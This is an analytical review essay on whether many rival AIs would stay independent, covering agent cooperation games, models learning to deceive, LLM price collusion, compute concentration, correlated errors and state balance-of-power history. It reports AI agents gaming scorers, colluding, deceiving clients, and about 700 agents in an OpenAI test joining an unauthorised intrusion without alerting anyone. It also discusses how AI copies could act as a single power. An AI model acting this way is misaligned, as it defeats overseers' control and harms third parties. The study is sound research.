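*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested four newer models on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. The models wrote strategies under aggressive, cooperative or neutral instructions, and agents in populations of 12 then copied whichever type earned more until only one type was left. When the three types started in equal numbers and made no mistakes, the cooperative type won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompting style.

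Aggressive agents did much better when they started with eight of the 12 places and every move had a 10% chance of coming out wrong. With one model, they took over in 77% of runs, which is not far above the 67% expected by chance for a type that starts with eight of 12 places. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models, whereas GPT-4o had been the least cooperative in the earlier experiment. The games differ, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that cooperation is a lasting trait of one company's models.

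Cooperation is easier in pairs than in large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each chose a model and told it to act either selfishly or for the group. Users tended to copy the choices of others who earned more. Agents saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, not which ones. In larger groups, selfish instructions came to dominate and the population earned little overall.

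The payoffs in one of their games help explain this. Each unit that an agent contributes is doubled and then shared equally, so the contributor gets back half of what it gave in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. People would face the same incentive, so the result isn't evidence that AIs are especially selfish. It suggests that well-disposed models won't be enough to protect a resource shared by huge numbers of anonymous agents, unless someone can identify and penalise those who take too much.

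### Learning to mislead

Competition can also reward an agent for misleading the people who choose it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open-weight models write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each task, GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people who chose between two drafts. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning drafts.

Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product information didn't mention the material. The largest increase was in disinformation in one model's social media posts, which rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The other model's disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. False sales claims remained rare, rising from 0.9% to 1.4% for one model and from 2.3% to 2.6%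 for the other.

It is less clear that these falsehoods won customers. The model whose false sales claims rose from 0.9% to 1.4% gained almost nothing in sales from that training. The extra false claims may have been a side effect of the training itself. Comparing this model with one trained on randomly chosen drafts could test that. The other model's gains with simulated buyers extended to real people, who preferred its trained version's product descriptions in 56% of 925 choices.

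*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found far more dishonesty when agents competed for contracts. Bidders knew their own costs and abilities, but the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only their claims. GPT-4o also played an auditor that could compare the bids with the truth. After each win or loss, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

Agents given no guidance about honesty won 2% to 10% of bids before this revision and 20% to 48% after it. The share of their turns that contained a false claim rose for all six models (from 64% to 78% for GPT-5). But most of the dishonesty predated the revision, since the auditor had already found at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions.

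Ying and colleagues' experiment can't establish their claim that deception is evolutionarily stable. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can displace it once most of a population uses it, but each agent revised its instructions only once, and there was no population in which honest and dishonest types could spread or die out. When the researchers told agents to favour honesty in their revisions, Gemini won every bid, although the auditor still found falsehoods in about 40% of its turns. The client also couldn't check any claim before choosing, and the set-up largely left out reputation, which many real buyers use to protect themselves.

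### Sellers that keep prices high

Rival AIs may also cooperate at people's expense. Sellers collude tacitly when they keep prices above the competitive level without discussing it. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) studied two GPT-5.2 sellers that could see each other's prices but couldn't communicate. After every four markets, another model read both sellers' records and improved the instructions the sellers shared.

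After three rounds of this, the instructions advised sellers to keep a steady discount relative to their rival and to avoid matching its price exactly. Prices became more stable, and each seller's profit moved closer to what it would earn under a monopoly. The pattern carried over to four new markets. But the sellers had charged more than the competitive price before any optimisation, and their total profit did not rise significantly. Because one optimiser advised both sides, the set-up is more like two shops hiring the same consultant than two rivals adapting separately.

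More sellers can make collusion harder. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two AI sellers with long-term goals charged 22% more than the competitive price, three charged 36% more, four 11% and five 3%. Pairs charged 10% more when one seller cared only about immediate profit, and 7% more when one had less information about past prices. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

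The choice of model may matter as much as the number of sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulated markets of four sellers using cheap models from four companies, with 20 runs for each of 11 combinations of models. Four DeepSeek sellers charged about 13% more than the competitive price, close to the figure that Keppo and colleagues found for four sellers using an older DeepSeek model. Four Claude sellers charged over 40% more. Four GPT sellers' prices drifted above even the monopoly price, which lost them so many customers that they earned no extra profit.

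Mixing models did not reliably protect customers. In markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers, the sellers captured 92% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make, more than in markets with only Gemini or only Claude. Only the market with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market, at 2% compared with 40%. Lee traces the high prices in mixed markets to Gemini, which always opened with the highest price and then stopped responding to small price cuts by its rivals. Its rivals earned more by staying just below Gemini's price.

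These were the cheapest versions of each model, and they did little or no reasoning before each decision, so the ranking may not hold for stronger ones. More generally, sellers can be numerous, separately owned and built by different companies, and still fail to restrain one another in the way that benefits customers.

### From designed markets to open competition

In the experiments that copied successful agents, the researchers' own software did the copying. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models could copy themselves to other machines when instructed to. This is a form of heredity, since a copy had the same parameters and instructions as its parent and could sometimes make further copies. The tests did not demonstrate selection, because they did not make different variants compete to see which spread faster.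 They also did not show that a model would copy itself without being told to, or that it could succeed against well-defended machines.

Experiments with designed markets are useful for showing that an effect can occur and for isolating its cause. Pilgrim and colleagues could attribute the fall in accuracy to selection because they included a neutral condition and used agents that knew nothing about the market. It would be much harder to separate selection from planning in a study of real companies.

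Such markets are much worse at showing how often or how fast the same thing would happen outside the experiment. The researchers choose what earns money and keep that rule fixed, whereas real customers complain, sue or take their business elsewhere. Results from a dozen agents could also be too pessimistic or too optimistic about a population of millions, because cooperation that holds among four agents can fail among 64, and collusion that works for three sellers can fail for five.

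Lee cites a field study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. In places with two competing stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. That software was simpler than a language model, but the finding is some evidence that algorithmic collusion also happens outside the laboratory.

None of these experiments lets success build on itself in the way that could produce a dominant AI. A rich agent in the arithmetic market couldn't buy more chips, improve its underlying model or attack a competitor. The market always had 20 agents, and although one founder's descendants could fill all 20 places, no single agent could hold more than one.

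## Who holds the computing power and how large the leads are

Outside the laboratory, a successful company can buy more chips and use them to run a larger AI workforce with the same software. A balance between rivals would be easier to sustain if compute tended to stay spread out on its own. The evidence from the chip industry is mixed, because many companies own AI chips but a single company makes nearly all of them.

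### Who owns the chips

The fullest public estimates come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database the research group compiled from company filings, analysts' reports and its own study of data centres. It measures compute in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, so a chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations per second counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

Google owned about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) lists the next four owners as Microsoft with just under 3.5 million, Amazon with about 2.5 million, Meta with 2.25 million and Oracle with just over one million. Epoch AI calculated that the five companies together owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early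 2024.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each holder's percentage share and adding up the results. This index is 10,000 if one holder has everything and 1,000 if ten holders have equal shares. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal holders that would produce the same index.

The five largest owners of AI chips hold about 25%, 17%, 12%, 11% and 5% of the total, and the squares of these shares add up to about 1,200. The other owners add almost nothing if they are all small, and about 150 if each is as large as Oracle. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of all owners' squared shares, is therefore between about 1,200 and 1,350, the same as for seven or eight equal owners. US antitrust agencies' 2023 guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Google would pass that mark if it bought all of Microsoft's chips, because combining two shares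 raises the index by twice their product, here 850 points.

These figures are estimates, and the squaring in the index magnifies any errors. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records a double count that had inflated the world total by about 5%, and an error of that size changes the index by about 10%.

Nvidia's disclosures suggest a broader market than the ownership figures do. Epoch AI's *Methodology* quotes the company as saying that its five largest customers provided slightly over half of its data centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026, and that other customers led the growth. The five account for a larger share of all AI compute than of Nvidia's sales, partly because Google and Amazon also design their own chips.

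### Concentration at each layer

Owning chips is only one way to control compute. Chip designers and manufacturers also have some control, and governments can restrict who gets the chips. The table applies the same index to each layer, using the latest figures available for each. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and the table assumes its share is 95%.

| Layer | Largest holders | Index | Equivalent number of equal holders |
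|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML 100% | 10,000 | 1 |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC 95% | about 9,000 | 1.1 |
| Country where the chips end up | US 72%, China 10% | 5,300 to 5,600 | just under 2 |
| Chip design | Nvidia 66%, Google 20% | about 4,800 | 2.1 |
| High-speed memory for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | at least 3,300 | 3 at most |
| Compute used by the five leading developers | OpenAI 28%, Google DeepMind 26% of the five's total | about 2,200 | 4.5 |
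| Cloud services, including non-AI services | Amazon 28%, Microsoft 20%, Google 15% | at least 1,400 | 7 at most |
| Ownership of AI chips | Google 25%, Microsoft 17% | 1,200 to 1,350 | 7 to 8 |

The cloud shares come from Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026), and most of the chipmaking figures come from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that etch the finest features onto silicon. Chipmaking know-how is so hard to acquire that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all send their designs to TSMC instead of building their own factories.

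A company can therefore become dominant because its technology is difficult to make, without anyone setting out to control AI. This dominance lets TSMC and ASML withhold their products, but it doesn't let them use their customers' computing power. If TSMC stopped deliveries, its customers' existing chips would keep running, and TSMC would not gain an AI workforce of its own.

Competition at one layer can also weaken a dominant company at another. Google has begun selling its TPU chips to outside developers such as Anthropic. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that this competition saved OpenAI about 30% on its computing fleet before it had installed any TPUs.

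AI developers mostly use chips that other companies own. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five leading developers used about six million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or roughly 30% of the world's total. OpenAI, probably the largest user, had less than 9%. No developer was close to controlling most of the world's AI compute, but some depended on suppliers that could become more dangerous rivals than any other developer. Google, for example, both supplies Anthropic and competes with it.

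### How far apart the developers are

One way to turn a difference in compute into a lag is to work out how long ago the leader had the follower's present amount. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled during 2025. By Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of that year, and at that rate of growth, the lags behind OpenAI were:

- Google DeepMind: less than one month
- Anthropic: about three months
- Meta: about five months
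- SpaceXAI, formerly xAI: about nine months

DeepMind may have been ahead, since the estimate for DeepMind ranges from one million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The order could also change soon. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, and reports that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year while OpenAI's is growing threefold. If their compute grew at the same rates from the end of 2025, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI after about 16 months.

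A lag in compute is only a rough guide to a lag in ability, because a developer with better methods needs fewer chips. Tests of finished models measure ability more directly. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. If ability at cyber tasks doubled every 4.3 months, as METR's time horizon did from 2023, that lag would mean a gap in ability of about a factor of three. The lag may differ in other fields.

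The gap between the best American and Chinese models has narrowed since 2023 by the usual public measures. The website *US vs China*, citing Stanford's AI Index, puts the American lead at 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. These figures probably overstate how much China has caught up. The 2023 range seems to come from several different tests, while the 2026 figure comes from a leaderboard where people vote for the answer they prefer. Two models can please users about equally and still differ greatly in how well they handle a research problem that takes days.

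All these comparisons leave out models that developers have finished but not released. If the closed developers' best internal models were three months ahead of their public ones, and Z.ai released its models as soon as they were finished, the cyber gap would be nine to ten months instead of six to seven. Researchers' use of coding agents gives outsiders a hint of internal progress. Epoch AI estimates that the value of this use at OpenAI has recently been doubling about every month, far faster than the company's compute has grown. But use could grow because models improved, because they became cheaper or because researchers changed their habits, so outsiders can't infer the size of the hidden lead from it.

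### Why small budgets can keep up

American companies attracted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025 and Chinese companies $12.4 billion, according to *US vs China*. These figures leave out much of what governments and established technology companies spend, but the difference is still hard to reconcile with a small gap in ability between American and Chinese AI. Chinese companies can probably stay close with less money largely because followers can avoid repeating the leaders' work.

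Experiments take up most of a leader's research compute, and a follower that already knows which ones worked can skip many of the others. Published papers provide some of this knowledge. Researchers who change employers bring more, including knowledge of failed experiments, which companies seldom publish.

Developers that are behind can also train their models on a leading model's answers, a method called distillation. It is cheap, but it passes on a skill only as far as the answers show it. Releasing a model's weights spreads its abilities more completely, and the developer can't recall the weights once they are released.

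Better methods can also make up for smaller size. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model that matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Its developers did this by pruning, deduplicating and selecting their data. The two models may not be equal on other tasks, but the result shows that matching an expensive model doesn't always require a large budget.

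### What keeps newcomers out

The cost of computing power, however, favors the companies already ahead. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025, and few newcomers could raise that much. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they have less to reinvest.

Companies need electricity and memory as well as money. A company that can't secure power can't use its chips, and OpenAI's data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about as much as 1.5 million American homes. Memory was perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025. Shortages tend to favour buyers that can sign large contracts years ahead.

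Mergers can concentrate and spread compute at the same time. xAI was the only major independent AI developer that owned most of its compute until SpaceX bought it, which left one fewer independent developer. But SpaceX has since rented some of its data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own AI division.

### The chip rules

Estimates of China's share of AI compute differ mostly because they count different things. Chinese companies had bought just over 5% of the world's total by the end of 2025, including Huawei's chips but excluding smuggled ones. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute, 660,000 H100-equivalents (with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million), would raise this to about 9%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the share that has ended up in China since 2022 at about 10%, based on tracing chips through customs records. In an Epoch AI database of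 large clusters, China's share was 15% in May 2025, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that such data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance.

None of these figures includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. For years the United States limited the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers could rent time on the same chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Some may also have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control office, responded in May that such purchases had needed licences since 2023.

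In November 2026 the government moved against renting. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two main changes:

- Advanced chips need a licence if they go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
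- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

The rule took effect on November 19, and existing providers have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm suggests that Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them abroad. That would leave them more dependent on Huawei and smuggled chips for training, which determines how good their models are.

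Huawei can't fill the gap soon. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% as much in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made for it in 2028, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's.

### How much of this is policy

Chips seem to be spread among American companies mostly for commercial reasons. Nvidia sells to all of them, and export rules do not determine how many chips Microsoft buys compared with Meta. Cloud companies profit from renting to several developers, and the developers want more than one supplier.

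The gap between countries owes much more to governments. Nvidia had about 66% of China's market for AI chips in 2024, but said it was "effectively foreclosed from competing in China's data center computing market" in its annual filing for the 2026 financial year, quoted by Tom's Hardware. A different decision by the US government could have narrowed the gap considerably. The think tank CFR estimated that three million exported H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so those chips would have more than doubled the computing power China had at the end of 2025.

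The US loosened its export rules in January 2026, when it began to consider licences for chips such as the H200 case by case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. But Tom's Hardware reports that US regulators require Chinese buyers to use H200s only inside China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations. A company that obeyed both rules would have almost no use for the chips.

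Without export controls, China would probably have several times as much compute as it does now but still less than the United States, because American companies have far more revenue and investment, and the largest cloud businesses. The controls make the world less multipolar between countries but leave competition among American companies largely intact. They also give China a reason to build a separate supply chain, which could eventually weaken the dominance of Nvidia and TSMC.

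### After a jump in capability

Today's figures are a better guide to a short takeoff than to a long one. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the world's total grew at that rate, it would rise by only about a quarter in three months, so whoever owned the chips at the start of a takeoff that short would still own most of them at the end. Over three years the total would grow about 16-fold, and the chips from the start would make up only about 6% of it.

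Even one year can change the ranking. At the same rate, a company with a quarter of the world's compute that bought nothing for a year would fall to 10%, while a newcomer that bought half of the year's new chips would hold 30%. Figures from the end of 2025 are therefore already old. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, about half the TPU compute Google owned at the end of 2025.

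A jump in capability could also change how owners use the chips they already have. At the end of 2025, Google owned about three times as much compute as DeepMind used. If DeepMind's AI became far more valuable than anything else Google could run, Google could take chips from its other products and from cloud customers, including Anthropic, and roughly triple DeepMind's compute without buying more. Contracts would slow this down, but the shift would strengthen DeepMind and weaken Anthropic. OpenAI owns very few chips, so it would have to persuade its suppliers to reallocate theirs.

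If a leader whose AI did most of its research stopped publishing and stopped selling access to its best models, competitors could quickly lose their cheapest legal ways to catch up.

A government could change the balance more abruptly than any company could. If the US government took control of the five largest owners' chips in an emergency, it would hold 71% of the world's AI compute, and the ownership index would rise from about 1,300 to more than 5,000.

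## Whether many AIs act independently

Even if control of chips remains spread among many parties, the AIs that run on them may not be independent of one another. Two agents may have the same weights, training data, controlling company or goal.

The case for many AIs depends on the assumption that they won't all fail at once or all take the same side. Failing together is easier to measure than taking the same side, because researchers can give many models the same test and compare their mistakes.

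### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

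Coming from the same company made little difference, raising the rate of matching errors by about two percentage points in the first set and seven in the second. In the first set, accuracy mattered more than company. Two models from different companies would match on about 60% of their shared errors if both had average accuracy, and on about 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate.

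Models may therefore grow more alike as they improve, though faulty answer keys could explain part of this pattern. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to make the same mistake.

Some models from different companies may also be less independent than they appear. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

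### Copies compared with rivals' models

Copies of a single model are more alike than models from different developers. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had small open models choose between a true and a false answer to questions about common misconceptions. The errors of two copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.40 between models from four different developers.

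If the errors of *N* agents have a correlation of *ρ*, the group is worth

*N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

independent forecasters. As *N* grows, this approaches 1/*ρ*, which the table gives as the upper limit. The table also includes a test in which copies of one model played different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert.

| Type of group | Correlation between errors | Worth of ten agents, in independent forecasters | Upper limit for any number of agents |
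|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Copies of one model in different roles | 0.44 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Models from different developers | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

Begin and colleagues also let copies bet against each other in a simulated prediction market. Ten copies together were right 67.6% of the time and 40 copies 69.6%, no better than one copy alone (70.2%).

Much of the similarity seems to come from the stage of training that teaches a model which answers people prefer. In one family of open models, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 before that stage to 0.80 after it in the smaller model, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. A standard method for making models more helpful may also make their mistakes more uniform.

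Larger commercial models can look even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. However, the errors of competent human forecasters would also be highly correlated, because when an event that everyone considered unlikely happens, everyone's error is large and in the same direction. The models may also have seen some of the outcomes in their training data.

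These correlations are between mistakes on tests, not between aims, so they can't simply replace the 0.5 in the earlier example of 100 AIs with correlated alignment.

### What counts as independent

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that researchers can reach very different conclusions about whether models act independently, depending on how they expect independent models to behave and which models and questions they compare.

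Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard. Two models each miss 10% of the easy questions and 70% of the hard ones, and their errors are independent within each half. Over the whole test, their errors still have a correlation of about 0.38, which is close to what Begin and colleagues found between developers. So most of that correlation could come from questions that are hard for nearly every model.

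Two AIs may fail on the same questions because they share a flaw or because the questions are hard. Either way, one is less useful for catching the other's mistakes. The cause matters when deciding whether to pay for more varied models, because variety can help only if the cause is a shared flaw.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They compared each pair of models with the others in the study, which all faced the same questions, to judge whether the pair shared unusually many wrong answers. To measure how differently two models produce text, they collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a file compressor. Two texts that share many patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. As a control, they repeated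 this with the characters scrambled, which removed the effect of length and character frequency.

Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers on all ten later tests. The average correlation was a modest −0.22 after adjusting for the models' ability and for differences in what their answers meant. Tieman and Markou then used the measure to pick varied teams of five from 38 models, with each team deciding by majority vote. These teams gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable teams picked without the measure. Today's models thus differ in useful ways, but even careful selection left most of the errors in place.

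### When AIs check one another

Shared mistakes weaken any plan to have AIs supervise each other. Kim and colleagues had some models grade other models' answers. A grader accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

AIs with shared flaws can also leave people with fewer real alternatives than the number of AIs suggests. In a simulation with real CVs, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had picked at random. Good human recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak candidates, so shared flaws explain only part of the difference.

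### Coordination among copies

AIs that make the same mistakes might still compete, so an incident in July 2026 is better evidence about whether they will take the same side.

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and intended to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them began to communicate on an unauthorised message board. About 700 went on to join an intrusion at Hugging Face.

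The trouble began with unsolvable tasks, which the test's designers estimate made up 30% to 40% of the total. Agents stuck on these looked for a way to pass anyway. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read their records and disqualify them. OpenAI was not running such a check. The agents seem to have intruded mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group.

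The agents organised themselves quickly, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. A few became coordinators and assigned work, which others accepted and sometimes divided further. They developed conventions for claiming a job, calling a pause and vetoing a plan. Some ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though this would probably make them fail their own tasks.

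That last behaviour is surprising, since each agent had its own task to pass, but the sacrifice was often small. Coordinators looked for volunteers that had little budget left or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One agent with some budget left promised to take part, tried to delay, and apparently gave in after another agent pressured it.

The coordination also broke down at times. Agents overwrote each other's work, and one accidentally impersonated another. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky step, received none and went ahead.

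### Whether any agents refused or reported the others

Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the intrusion began, over 90% joined it. These agents had already chosen to spend time on a board where most of the work was about cheating, so the figure is not an estimate of how many AI agents in general would join such an attack.

METR describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out. Another took part but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third, which had a leading role in the intrusion, vetoed a plan to email the owner of some private data because it considered this manipulation of a real person.

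No agent alerted a human. METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some decided it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it, though none looked for one.

If each of the 700 agents had had an independent 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none would do so would have been less than 0.1%. So either the inclination to report was much rarer than that, or something the agents had in common suppressed it. The common factor could have been their training, the lack of an obvious way to report, or the example of the others. One agent recognised that the intrusion was outside its task but reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

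These counts are approximate because the investigators had six days on site and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the intrusion. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. Kim and colleagues found the same weakness when models graded answers from their own company's models.

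### Why the agents cooperated

About 95% of the agents involved ran on a single model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Being copies may have helped the agents cooperate. They often understood each other's cryptic messages at once, and METR suggests this was because the same or similar AIs were working on similar problems. But they also had a strong common interest, since any general way to fool the scorer would help all of them. One researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations. METR did not investigate this.

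The incident therefore shows that agents from one developer can form a large working group without any human asking them to, but it doesn't show how much their shared weights contributed. Researchers could separate the effect of shared weights from that of a shared task by giving identical copies conflicting tasks, or by giving models from different developers the same task.

### One actor or many rivals

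If copies often behave this way, a population of AIs could become a single actor that its owner does not control. Suppose ten companies each rent 100,000 agents from the same developer. The companies are ten competing powers as long as the agents follow orders, but if the agents together pursued an aim of their own, they would be a single power with a million members spread across all ten companies. A plan that relies on other AIs to restrain a dangerous one would then fail, because those AIs would share its aim.

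Coordination would be harder among agents with opposed aims. In the OpenAI test, one agent's success took nothing away from another's, so an agent usually gave up little by helping. Agents competing for the same contract, or attacking and defending the same network, would lose by helping each other.

Even identical copies can work against each other if their instructions conflict. In some of their simulated markets, Begin and colleagues told some copies to bet against the truth. Those copies tended to be wrong where the honest ones were right, and the correlation between the two groups' errors was −0.33. However, unlike the agents on the message board, the copies could see only the market price and could not talk or make a deal.

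The incident also did not test agents from rival developers. METR mentions reports of similar message boards among other companies' agents, so the behavior may not be limited to OpenAI's models. That is still different from agents of two competing companies working together, which they might do where both would gain. In Lee's simulated markets, for example, Gemini and Claude sellers together kept prices high.

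AIs with opposed aims can still share flaws, so one attack could disable them all, much as a single shock disables every AI in Lo and Zhao's model.

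## What the history of rival states shows

Even among AIs with separate owners and opposed aims, one could win if the others failed to combine against it in time. Advanced AIs have never had to choose whether to combine against a rising rival, but states have for thousands of years. Their history bears on two claims in the debate about AI: that coalitions stop a rising leader, and that a large technological lead brings lasting dominance.

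### How often coalitions stopped the leader

In international relations, balance-of-power theory holds that no state comes to dominate a system of independent states, because the others see the danger and either ally against the strongest state or build up their own strength. Kenneth Waltz, its best-known modern advocate, thought it applied in every period, but most of the evidence came from Europe in the last five centuries.

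*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight studies of other places and times. They cover the Assyrian empire and its neighbours, the Greek city-states that faced Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. In these cases, the editors write, "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony, not balance."

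Hegemony requires less control than a singleton. The editors define hegemony as effective control over another state's foreign policy, and they treat a system as hierarchical if one state dominates most of it. Rome qualifies even though the Parthian Empire and many German tribes stayed outside its control. Two of the eight studies concern Rome, so they don't amount to eight independent tests.

Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why balancing might fail. Each government hopes that others will do the fighting, and some join the strongest state for a share of the spoils. Governments may also misjudge which state is most dangerous, because several are usually trying to expand, and an alliance against the old leader can help a new one take its place. Copying the leader's reforms is slow because a king who wants a better army or tax system has to overcome the people who profit from the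 existing one. If a state can govern what it conquers, each new province helps pay for taking the next.

Newcomers can restore a balance of power. Russia and later the United States entered European politics from the edges and helped to contain the states at the centre. New AI developers might do the same, if they could afford the chips they need.

*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, which summarises a review of four books, concludes that the evidence contradicts the strong form of the theory. The evidence might be consistent with a weaker form, in which states feel pressure to balance each other's power but do not necessarily succeed.

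### How Qin conquered its rivals

*Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui, 2004) compares Europe from 1495 to 1815 with the rival states of ancient China from 656 to 221 BCE. For three centuries, much as the theory predicts, one Chinese state after another tried to dominate the rest and failed because of overexpansion, internal quarrels or resistance from the others.

Qin, a weaker state in the far west, began a series of reforms in 356 BCE. It gave land to every registered man and taxed the harvest heavily. It conscripted soldiers, rewarded them for victories and punished them for desertion. Officials chosen on merit replaced the nobility and carried the government's orders down to individual households. Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers in the three centuries before the reforms, and 51 of the 95 after them.

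Alliances responded to those 51 wars only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of the alliances, and the other three beat it without doing enough damage to stop its rise. The other six states fought each other in 27 of the 95 wars. For decades Qi looked at least as dangerous as Qin, and Qin encouraged the others to unite against Qi. Qin stood out as the main threat only after they had crushed Qi in 284 BCE, and by then most of Qin's rivals were badly weakened.

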